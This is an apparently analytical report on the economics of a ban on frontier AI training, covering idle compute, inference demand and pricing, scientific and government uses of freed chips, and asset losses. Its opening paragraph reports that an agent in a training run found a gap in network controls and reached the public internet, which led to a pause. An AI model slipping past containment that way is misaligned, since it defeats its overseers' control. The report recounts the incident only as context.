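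The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which those models used tools. Training resumed on October 1. Bonifacic's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* (2026) reported that on September 29, during the pause, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan and cut back what subscribers got for $200.

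So OpenAI was rationing service to its best customers while some of its research machines were less busy. It has not disclosed how it used the spare computing power. Time's report on the summer pause, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), describes a shift of resources toward safety, which could mean staff as well as chips. OpenAI did give safety research priority when it moved paused jobs to more secure machines.

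New monitoring also takes computing. OpenAI estimates that the systems it uses to watch its models need about 20 percent as much computing as the inference they monitor. A company spokesperson said the estimate covered internal research and that customers would not bear the cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a treaty required the same monitoring for all inference, that monitoring would occupy perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the machines that a broad ban would free, and somebody would have to pay for it.

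The spare chips may instead have gone to customers and made little difference. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the summer pause freed a similar share, it freed only 5 to 7 percent of the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, or nearly 10 percent a month. At that rate, the freed machines would have covered two or three weeks of growth. The September pause probably freed more, but it lasted only 11 days.

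A company that expects to restart training within days has little reason to reassign its machines, and reassigning them can cause errors. In February 2026, one group of paid ChatGPT models failed under heavy traffic because its capacity had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation. OpenAI reported that when engineers shifted machines between services to help, some had incompatible settings and caused more errors. Under a permanent ban, owners would have time to fix such problems and a strong reason to do so.

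Some of the paused work was inference. Right after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The September pause also covered tool use. Both pauses therefore differed from a ban on training alone.

The shortage is better evidence of demand than the pauses. OpenAI also stopped sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023. Its computing capacity then rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, yet in 2026 it was turning away customers for a plan ten times as expensive. But these customers wanted a flat monthly price, which is a bargain for anyone who runs agents all day. Many would use less if they had to pay for each token. They also rushed to buy because a new model had just appeared, and a ban would put an end to new models.

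### Why demand could disappoint

Most companies are adopting AI more slowly than the revenue figures suggest. Gallup found that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in mid-2025, up from 21 percent two years earlier, which is growth of nearly 40 percent a year. Only 8 percent used it every day, though that share had doubled in a year. Use at work has continued to rise only gradually. The number of tokens processed has grown many times faster, so most of the increase must come from people who already used AI and now use far more of it. An owner hoping to fill millions of chips would rely on a fairly small group of heavy users.

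To limit spending, some of those users' employers now cap how many tokens a worker or team may use. Others have moved routine work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which usually cost less. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among hundreds of models, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025.

A budget cap limits a company's spending more than its desire for AI, so the company might buy more tokens if the price fell. A company that switches to an open-weight model still needs chips to run it and may well rent them from the same data centers. But if the new model is smaller, each task takes less machine time, so the data centers would need more tasks to keep the same number of chips busy.

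The lack of visible profit from using AI is more worrying. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only 39 percent of respondents attributed any effect on their company's operating profit to AI, and most of those put it at less than 5 percent. Companies were still reporting little effect in 2026. They can pay for experiments for a few years out of curiosity or fear of falling behind, but eventually their finance departments will ask for evidence of a return.

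This is partly because agents still make mistakes on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. People can still save time with a model that needs checking, but they cannot leave it to run thousands of jobs unattended, which is the kind of use that could fill 11 million H100-equivalents.

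### How many months of growth

Suppose a ban takes effect at the end of 2026, the five largest developers then have about 21 million H100-equivalents of computing, and no new chips arrive. The ban would free as much computing as these companies already use for inference if research takes half of the total, and twice as much if research takes two-thirds.

Let F be the freed computing, I the computing already used for inference, and g the number of times demand multiplies in a year. The freed machines are full after:

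months = 12 × ln(1 + F/I) ÷ ln(g)

| Growth in demand | If research took half | If research took two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times a year, as capacity for agent work grew in 2026 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2.6 times a year, as raw computing grew in 2026 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 1.8 times a year, as the forecasts for 2030 imply | 14 months | 22 months |

If a narrow ban freed only the machines used for final training runs, one or two months of demand growth at the middle rate would fill them. The freed machines could also serve other companies' customers, which would shorten all of these times. More efficient software would let each chip handle more of the existing work, so filling the machines would take longer unless the software also led people to use more AI.

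If the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2026 from 16 million H100-equivalents, the industry installed about 32 million that year. A broad ban would free 11 to 14 million, or four to five months of installations at that rate. The industry put the new chips to use in 2026, although some of that use was for research.

New chips are the larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and customers have already ordered many of the next chips. If demand and supply both grew 2.6-fold a year after a ban, the spare half or two-thirds of capacity would stay spare indefinitely unless prices fell enough to attract more use. If demand grew 4.6-fold a year while supply still grew 2.6-fold, measured in the same units, the gap would close in 15 to 23 months.

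Owners would probably cancel some orders once they saw machines standing idle. The MIRI draft's cap on chip production would reduce the supply of new chips further. The cap is meant to make the treaty easier to enforce, but it would also protect the owners of existing machines from new competition. If few new chips arrived and demand grew at even the slowest of the three rates, customers would fill the freed machines in less than two years, well within the working life of a new chip.

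## What would happen to prices and demand if models stopped improving?

Customers would fill the freed machines within two years only if demand kept growing after a ban. Some of today's demand is for whichever model is newest, and a ban would end that demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models, none of which had existed in February, handled about 60 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025.

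Most new releases, however, did little to raise total use on OpenRouter above its existing trend. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from older versions, though xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seems to have added to total use. Growth might therefore survive the loss of any one release, but the trend may depend on a steady supply of better models. A single launch can still matter a great deal. In September 2026, Astra used up OpenAI's spare capacity within days.

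### Learning to use existing models

Kokotajlo predicts an internet-sized transformation after a freeze because, he told 80,000 Hours, people have hardly begun to explore what today's models can do or to build software and businesses around them. He gives no calculation. Even if he is right, data center owners may not profit, just as much of the internet's early fiber earned nothing for years.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before a large company that sells food does. The large company has to consult its lawyers, change its security permissions and set up the product for its staff. Large companies like this would keep signing up for some time after a freeze.

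Patel thinks people often blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models aren't good enough. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, so a capable one should be easier to bring in than a new employee. Yet companies still go to great trouble to hire people. If Patel is right, many potential customers are waiting for a better model, which they wouldn't get under a ban.

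MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. As evidence, they note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. Their subject is local opposition to new data centers, which they expect to push developers away from training and toward useful applications.

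But Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to the investor Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*. Customers may want a better model but refuse to pay double for it.

The OpenRouter data support the argument better. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on an index of test results, but about 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. But programming used the strongest models on average, translation used the weakest, and programmers moved to new models quickly. Since coding is the largest market for agents, the claim that existing models suffice is weakest for the customers who would use the most computing capacity.

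MacCarthy and Klaus themselves warn that a business built on inference may not be profitable. Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024.

### How far prices would fall

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported that the cost per task of matching the best models of a year earlier had fallen to 6 percent of what it had been, a seventeenfold drop.

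But the average price customers paid hardly changed in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models as the old ones became cheaper. After a ban, customers would have no better models to move to, so the average price would start to fall along with the price of a fixed level of ability. Developers would then need to sell many more tokens to earn the same revenue.

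Prices would probably fall more slowly than they have so far, because much of the decline came from training new models that do the same work more cheaply. For example, OpenAI says its GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' reading list *AI agents*. A ban would stop most such replacements, but the MIRI draft would still allow small models to be trained with inspectors' approval. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 10 billion weights could train on about 17 trillion tokens before reaching the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Simple tasks might therefore keep getting cheaper.

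Better software can also reduce the cost of running an existing model. OpenAI reports that improved code cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 percent. Reducing the cost to about a third of its original level would take five cuts of that size.

Competition can lower prices faster. On July 30, three weeks after launch, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent. Price cuts usually come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). If Luna's running costs fell about as much as Sol's, efficiency explains only a small part of Luna's price cut. Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

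Anyone with suitable chips can sell the use of an open-weight model, so its price is a rough guide to what models would sell for under competition. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 prices for two of Meta's Llama models with the cost of renting the GPUs to run them. The prices appeared to be less than double that cost. By late 2025, about 90 companies were selling inference, mostly on open-weight models, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

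### Would a ban let rivals catch up?

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap looks wider on tests with secret questions, which developers cannot train for as easily. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on those tests and four to six months on public ones.

Whether the gap lasts depends on the type of ban. Plan A limits how capable a model may be, so followers could keep training until they reached the limit, and the leaders' advantage might disappear within a year. The MIRI draft limits training itself, which would stop the followers too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly six times the draft's ceiling. Unless much better algorithms brought such a run under the ceiling, the followers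 would stay several months behind while the treaty lasted, and the leading developers could keep charging extra for their better models.

Customers have been willing to pay more for closed models. In 2025 these models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average, according to Nagle and Yue (2025). Demirer and colleagues found that open models were almost 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, but still accounted for a minority of use. Customers may value reliability, privacy or support, which the tests do not measure.

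That loyalty may be weakening. In July 2026, Forkast cited a CNBC finding that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, processed 46 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users can change models more easily than most, so the shift is probably slower elsewhere.

### Would lower prices bring in more money?

The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If e is 0.7, a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 0.7 percent. With constant elasticity, cutting the price by a factor k multiplies use by kᵉ. Each token then brings in 1/k as much, so:

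new revenue = old revenue × kᵉ ÷ k = old revenue × kᵉ⁻¹

If prices fall to a third (k = 3), the effect on chip owners depends on the cause. If better software let each chip produce three times as many tokens, the machine time needed would change by the same factor as revenue. If developers instead accepted lower margins, machine time would rise in proportion to the number of tokens.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Machine time, if software improved | Machine time, if margins shrank |
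|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 2.16 | × 0.72 | × 0.72 | × 2.16 |
| 1 | × 3 | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 |
| 1.3 | × 4.17 | × 1.39 | × 1.39 | × 4.17 |

If the elasticity were 0.7, more efficient software would leave over a quarter of the machines now doing inference idle, in addition to those a ban had freed. If it were 1.3, inference would need more machines than it does now. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

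Demirer and colleagues tried to measure the elasticity by comparing companies that sold the same open-weight model at different prices. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. But they believe the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run, because switching to a cheaper seller of the same model is easier than finding new uses for AI, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those switches automatically. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also concludes that overall demand is inelastic, which means e is below 1, but it found that some very cheap models led people to use AI for far more tasks.

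A sale in 2026 seems at first to suggest the opposite. OpenRouter offered Terra and Luna at half price from July 27 to August 14, and OpenAI's own cuts brought the total discounts to 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. If price were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

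The sale was not the only cause, because both models were less than three weeks old when it began and were still gaining users. When it ended, their prices doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the sale. About three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. After a ban, developers could still cut prices to take customers from one another, but the industry as a whole could not grow that way.

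Revenue would probably fall at first if prices dropped sharply. Over several years, demand could grow enough to more than offset the lower prices (an elasticity above 1) as companies redesign their work around cheaper AI. The industry's history doesn't show how much demand responds to price alone, because models improved while prices fell.

### What developers would save

Developers could cope with some loss of revenue because they would no longer have to pay for the next model. Amodei gives a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. If a ban canceled the next model, the company would make $3 billion that year instead.

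Amodei expects the growth in training costs to level off eventually even without a ban. In his example of that stage, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for research and half for inference. Inference brings in $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion before salaries and other costs. The gross margin on inference is 67 percent. A developer covers its computing bill as long as this margin is larger than research's share of the bill, which is 50 percent here.

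A ban would cut the research share to nearly zero, but it could also reduce the margin. Patel argues that a developer can charge more than its rivals only while its model is better. He says a company that stopped training would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margin.

Amodei replies that margins can last in an industry with few companies. He compares AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies make reasonable profits because it takes so much money and skill to enter. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. The textbook model he has in mind, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, assumes that each company chooses how much to sell, knowing that extra sales will lower the price for everyone. If n equal companies sell the same product, then:

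margin = 1 ÷ (n × e)

With an elasticity of 1, the margin would be 33 percent with three companies, 25 percent with four, and about 1 percent with ninety. A margin of 33 percent would be ruinous for a developer that used half its computing for research, but comfortable for one that used almost none. Amodei's account therefore still holds under a freeze if a few companies keep a real advantage over the open-weight models, but not if customers come to see those models as good enough.

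The saving would also take time. Developers reserve data centers a year or two in advance, and Amodei says that even a one-year error in forecasting growth could bankrupt a company that bought too much. When a ban began, the developer in his example would still owe $100 billion a year for computing, half of it for machines it had used for research that was now banned.

Now treat that developer as the whole industry. To fill the idle half with inference at once, it would have to cut prices until customers bought twice as much:

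| Elasticity | Price needed, compared with before | Revenue | Left after paying for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37% | $111 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 | 50% | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| 1.3 | 59% | $176 billion | $76 billion |

If the elasticity were 0.7, developers as a group would do better to leave the extra machines idle and keep the old prices, which would still earn them $50 billion. But each company would be tempted to fill its own machines, since it would have to pay for them either way. With continued adoption at the growth rate that forecasts for 2030 imply, developers could fill the machines at the old prices in about 14 months.

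### One company or all of them

If only one company stopped training, it would get the same savings, but its customers would soon leave. Amodei says this is why no developer simply keeps serving its current models. In his example, the company would save $50 billion a year on research but put $150 billion of revenue at risk. On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually holds first place for only a few months.

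MacCarthy and Klaus describe this as a prisoner's dilemma: each company spends heavily on training because it fears its rival will. They think a shortage of new data centers would weaken the pressure to spend. A ban that covered every serious competitor would reduce it much more, because no company could lose customers to a rival's next model.

The halt would have to include China. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers could match the frozen American models in four to ten months, judging by the current gap, and then overtake them. The American companies would be in much the same position as a company that had stopped alone.

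If the ban covered everyone, customers would gain most from the lower prices, although they would give up the better models they might otherwise have had. Developers would lose some of their margin but save the cost of research. The leading developers could gain overall, while those still behind when the ban began would have little chance to catch up.

Chip owners would lose their research tenants but gain a larger share of what customers spend. At Amodei's margin of 67 percent, $33 of every $100 that a customer pays goes to computing. If a company rents chips to run an open-weight model and charges less than double its costs, more than $50 goes to computing. But customers would spend less in total if they moved to cheaper models and bought few extra tokens. Tokens cannot be stored, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out, so owners cannot save unused machine time for later. Those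 without tenants would accept any rent that covered their running costs, which would lower other owners' rents as their contracts expired.

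## Could drug discovery, climate modeling and other science pay for the machines?

Data center owners who cannot find enough customers for chatbots and agents could offer their machines to scientists, since a ban on frontier training would still allow most scientific computing. Climate modelers alone could use all of the chips. But research budgets are small compared with what AI companies spend, and in fields such as drug discovery, many laboratories already have more ideas than they can test.

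### Three kinds of scientific computing

The oldest kind of scientific computing is physical simulation, which can show how air flows over a wing or how a drug molecule fits into a protein. Much of it needs 64-bit arithmetic, which the newest AI chips do slowly.

Scientists also use narrow models, such as those that predict protein shapes or tomorrow's weather. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, counted more than 2,600 of these models, and the scientists they surveyed used them about as much as they used coding assistants. Most of the models need little computing. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its protein model, in about 11 days on 128 processor cores. In 2022, Meta predicted the shapes of 617 million proteins in two weeks on about 2,000 GPUs. Eleven million H100s could do that job in under four minutes. Few people need to repeat it, because Meta put the results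 online for free.

The third kind is a general model used as a research assistant. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Scientists' use of these models is ordinary inference, so the growth figures for inference already include it.

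Science is also a limited market. UNESCO counts about 9 million researchers worldwide. If each bought a $200-a-month subscription, they would pay about $22 billion a year. At the 67 percent margin in Amodei's example, about $7 billion of that would go to computing.

### What the world spends

The market research firm Hyperion tracks spending on technical computing, which includes engineering and industrial work as well as academic science. In *Market Update*, Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) put world spending at just over $70 billion in 2025, up 16.9 percent in a year. The total covers servers, storage, software, maintenance and cloud rental, according to insideHPC's *Hyperion* (2025).

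Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much every month. Their capital spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Much of that goes to buildings and power, so comparing equipment alone is fairer. IDC (2026) counts $318 billion of spending on AI servers and storage in 2025. Scientific and engineering users spent just under $30 billion on servers for their own sites, less than a tenth as much.

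The gap between spending on scientific computing and spending by large cloud companies is widening. ServerNews' *Рынок серверов для HPC и научных ИИ-задач вырос почти на 20 %* (2026) reports that sales of servers for high-performance computing and scientific AI are growing at nearly 20 percent a year. Capital spending by nine large cloud companies will more than double in 2026, to $957 billion, according to forecasts in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

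How many machines the scientific budget could support depends on their annual cost, which Epoch AI estimates at about $8.5 billion for a data center with one gigawatt of servers. That figure includes electricity, staff, repairs and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, with a return on the capital. It rises to about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

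- At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, $70 billion would support about 8 gigawatts of AI cluster. The range is 5 to 10 gigawatts.
- A GB200 rack draws about 130 kilowatts and equals about 180 H100s. If all the machines a broad ban freed at the end of 2026 were GB200s, they would draw 8 to 10 gigawatts. Older chips would draw more.
- Owning and running the freed machines would therefore cost at least $69 billion to $87 billion a year.

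The world's entire budget for scientific computing would roughly cover the freed machines, but only if scientists gave up every computer, program and cloud service they now pay for. The budget's growth is a better guide to how much computing they could add. It grew by about $10 billion in 2025, enough to support 1.2 gigawatts, which is a little more than the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists that site as the largest data center in the world.

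Science looks much more able to cover the machines' running costs. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion per gigawatt a year, or $5 billion to $6 billion for all the freed machines. One year's growth in scientific budgets would cover that, so scientists could keep many AI chips running at low rents.

Scientists may not want to rent a large AI cluster, even at a low price. Burke (2026) reported in *SC26*, an account of the industry's main conference in November 2026, that buyers were choosing systems sized for narrow scientific problems instead of gigawatt sites. An owner could divide a large cluster among many scientific tenants, but would need staff who understand scientific software.

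### Drug discovery

Drug companies have more money than most scientists, and several have competed to announce the industry's most powerful computer, according to *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026). Swissinfo reports that the record passed early on from the biotech company Recursion to a Danish machine with some public funding. Roche took the lead in number of chips in March 2026, according to *Roche claims pharma's largest GPU footprint at NVIDIA's flagship GTC event* (Buntz, 2026). *Pharma group BMS doubles down on AI for research* (Davison, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb then ordered eight racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. IntuitionLabs also reports a smaller cluster at Amgen.

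| Owner | Announced | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amgen | 2024 | 248 |
| Recursion | May 2024 | 504 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation and a Danish state fund | October 2024 | 1,528 |
| Eli Lilly | October 2025 | 1,016 |
| Roche | March 2026 | over 3,500, some of them in the cloud |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | July 2026 | 576 |

Based on Nvidia's published speeds, all six together amount to fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents. A broad ban would free more than 500 times that many.

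The companies disclose little of what they pay. Fierce Pharma's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare* reports one of the few published sums, a $1 billion commitment by Lilly and Nvidia to a joint laboratory, which presumably covers staff as well as computing. Epoch AI's cost model implies about $16,000 a year per chip. At that rate, Lilly's machine would cost about $16 million a year and Roche's chips about $55 million, though a small cluster costs more per chip than a giant one.

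Lilly spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024. It could buy fifty times as much computing and still use less than a tenth of that budget. Adding machines would be quick too, since NVIDIA reports that Lilly's cluster took four months to build. Lilly could easily have bought more chips if it expected them to produce more drugs.

Biotech companies built around AI are keener on computing but have much less money. Recursion spent about $314 million on research and development in 2024, which could have supported 37 megawatts if it had all gone to computing.

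The main reason drug companies don't buy more computing is that their laboratories can test only so many molecules. Suppose a company's chemists can make and test 1,000 molecules a month. A program that scores a billion candidates instead of a million might pick a better 1,000, but the chemists would still test only 1,000. The company then tests the best of those in animals, and a few in people.

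Clinical trials take longer than the work that precedes them. The trade group BIO found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 had taken about ten and a half years from the first human trial to approval, and that only about 8 percent of drugs entering trials succeeded. If the work before trials takes four years and computers eliminate it, the drug arrives 28 percent sooner. Every extra candidate also needs its own trials, which cost far more than the computing that produced it.

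Extra computing would be worth much more if the drugs it produced failed less often. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of molecules discovered with AI passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly checks safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40 percent, close to the usual rate, passed the second stage, which tests whether the drug works. The samples were small, especially for the second stage. Buntz reported that by March 2026 none of the companies with large computing clusters had publicly linked a drug in trials to its cluster.

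Even if drug companies spent far more on AI computing, most of the freed machines would sit idle. Drug companies worldwide spend roughly $300 billion a year on research and development. A tenth of that would support about 3.5 gigawatts of AI clusters, some 200 times the size of the six above. The companies would probably have to take the money from the laboratories and trials that make the AI predictions useful.

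### More ideas than tests

The same problem appears across science. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

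The survey suggests that testing now limits many scientists more than thinking does. But its respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Scientists' impressions of their backlogs are also an imprecise measure, and most respondents did not say that their backlog had grown.

Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. He also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well.

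Robots could eventually speed up the testing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. The laboratories are also very expensive, so for now they compete with computing for the same budgets.

A growing backlog of untested ideas could increase demand for computing, because a scientist with 500 ideas and time to test ten has a good reason to pay for a simulation that ranks them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI agents in science already face this choice, because every simulation and every call to a model costs money before anything reaches a laboratory. Cheaper computing would let them rank more ideas, although the rankings would only be as good as the simulations.

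Demand could grow much faster in fields where experiments are run on computers. The same paper reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. But a broad ban would stop much of these researchers' work, because they work on AI. Mathematicians can also check an AI's proof by computer, but they have very little money. The mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation spends about $240 million a year, which would support 28 megawatts if it all went to computing.

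### Climate and weather

Climate modelers could use almost unlimited computing, and they don't have to wait for laboratory experiments. Their models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often about 100 kilometers wide. Those boxes are far too large to show a thunderstorm, so the models estimate the effect of storms with simplified formulas. With boxes one kilometer wide, a model can calculate the larger storms directly.

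Making the boxes in a climate model's map a hundredth as wide takes about a million times as much computing. The map needs 100 times as many boxes in each direction, or 10,000 times as many in all. The program must also run about 100 times as many time steps, because air crosses a smaller box sooner.

In 2025, a team led by German researchers ran ICON, a model of the whole Earth system, with boxes 1.25 kilometers wide. It used 20,480 Nvidia chips on JUPITER, a supercomputer in western Germany, and simulated about 146 days of climate per day. At that speed:

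- a single century takes about 250 days, or 14,000 chip-years;
- at $2 an hour for each chip, the low end of H100 rents in 2025, a century costs about $250 million;
- 11 to 14 million such chips could simulate 800 to 1,000 centuries a year.

Climate scientists could put hundreds of runs to good use, comparing different paths for carbon emissions and repeating each one from slightly different starting weather to separate lasting change from chance. Some of the freed chips would be too slow for this work, but the price is a larger obstacle.

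The main weather centers have far less money than that. In 2020, the UK government committed £1.2 billion over ten years to the Met Office's supercomputing. The same year, NOAA, the American weather agency, signed a ten-year contract worth up to $505 million for its forecasting computers. ECMWF, the European center, agreed to pay a little over €80 million for four years. Together, these commitments come to roughly $230 million a year, less than the price of one simulated century, and the centers need those computers for daily forecasts.

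Weather forecasting may soon need fewer chips. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of weather data, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. ECMWF began using its own machine-learning model, AIFS, for daily forecasts in February 2025, and estimates that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional one.

Weather centers could use some of the energy they save to run more forecasts. ECMWF runs about 50 versions of each forecast, with small differences in the starting conditions, to see how uncertain the forecast is. With a model that used a thousandth of the energy per version, it could run 1,000 versions on 2 percent of the energy it now uses for 50.

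Scientists still need physical simulation alongside learned models. Learned models train on records of past weather that scientists reconstruct with physical models, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of current weather that a physical model helps to produce. They are also harder to trust for a much warmer climate, which is absent from the records. Weather centers will therefore keep buying conventional computers, but learned models give them little reason to rent millions of AI chips.

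### Governments as the buyer

Climate modeling and much basic science produce benefits that nobody can easily sell, so governments would have to pay for most of the extra work. They already run several programs:

| Program | Money | Average per year | AI cluster it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, computing research program | about $1 billion a year | $1 billion | 0.12 GW |
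| US National AI Research Resource, as a federal task force proposed it in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | $0.4 billion | 0.05 GW |
| EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for European researchers | about €7 billion for 2021–2027 | $1.1 billion | 0.14 GW |
| China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, direct investment to mid-2024 | 43.5 billion yuan | $2.5 billion | 0.3 GW |

The four programs together would support about 0.6 gigawatts of machines, compared with at least 8 gigawatts freed. That estimate is generous because the programs' budgets also cover staff, software, buildings and networks. The American research resource has so far operated as a pilot that relies partly on computing donated by companies.

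The US and the European Union have larger plans. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at a national laboratory near Chicago. It would equal about 2 percent of the machines a broad ban would free. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission wants them to train very large models, so under a ban it would have to repurpose the sites or spend the money elsewhere.

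China has also subsidized the users. In 2025 Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan (about $83 million) in vouchers toward renting computing power. By then, some places in China had too many machines. Reuters reported that July that many data centers backed by local governments were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Officials had paid for buildings and chips, often in remote provinces, before they knew who would use them.

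A purchase guarantee could avoid some of that waste, because the machines already exist and the government would rent only what other customers left over. Its cost depends on the price it promises:

| What the government promises for all the freed machines | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| The full cost of owning and running them | $69–87 billion |
| The difference, if other customers' rents cover half the full cost | $34–44 billion |
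| Electricity only | $5–6 billion |

The most generous version would cost more than the US National Institutes of Health's budget of about $48 billion a year. The cheapest would cost about as much as the four existing programs combined. It would buy a great deal of science for the money but do little to help an owner repay debts.

A temporary guarantee would cost less. If no new chips arrived and demand for inference grew at the slowest of the rates considered earlier, customers would be using all the freed machines in 14 to 22 months. A government that paid the full cost of the idle machines until then would spend roughly $40 billion to $80 billion in all. At the fastest growth rate, it would spend about $14 billion to $33 billion. Several governments could share the cost, but new chips would increase it.

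A public guarantee would be less useful to lenders for two reasons. The US Congress funds most research agencies one year at a time, while a lender wants to know who will pay the rent for the next five years. And a guarantee that covered an owner's full costs would give the owner little reason to look for customers. A lower guaranteed price would preserve that incentive, but the owner would bear part of the loss.

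Governments could also buy the machines outright. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for one gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so the freed machines would cost around $240 billion to $310 billion if bought new. Used ones should be cheaper, particularly if a ban had just removed their main use. Lenders would get their money at once, and governments could give the machines to climate modelers or safety researchers without first finding a paying customer.

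## How far would permitted revenue fall short of what was invested and expected?

A government that wanted to buy used AI clusters would have to agree on a price with their owners, and a fair price depends on what the machines could still earn. Those earnings could be well below what the owners paid, and further below what their investors hoped to make.

### What one gigawatt costs

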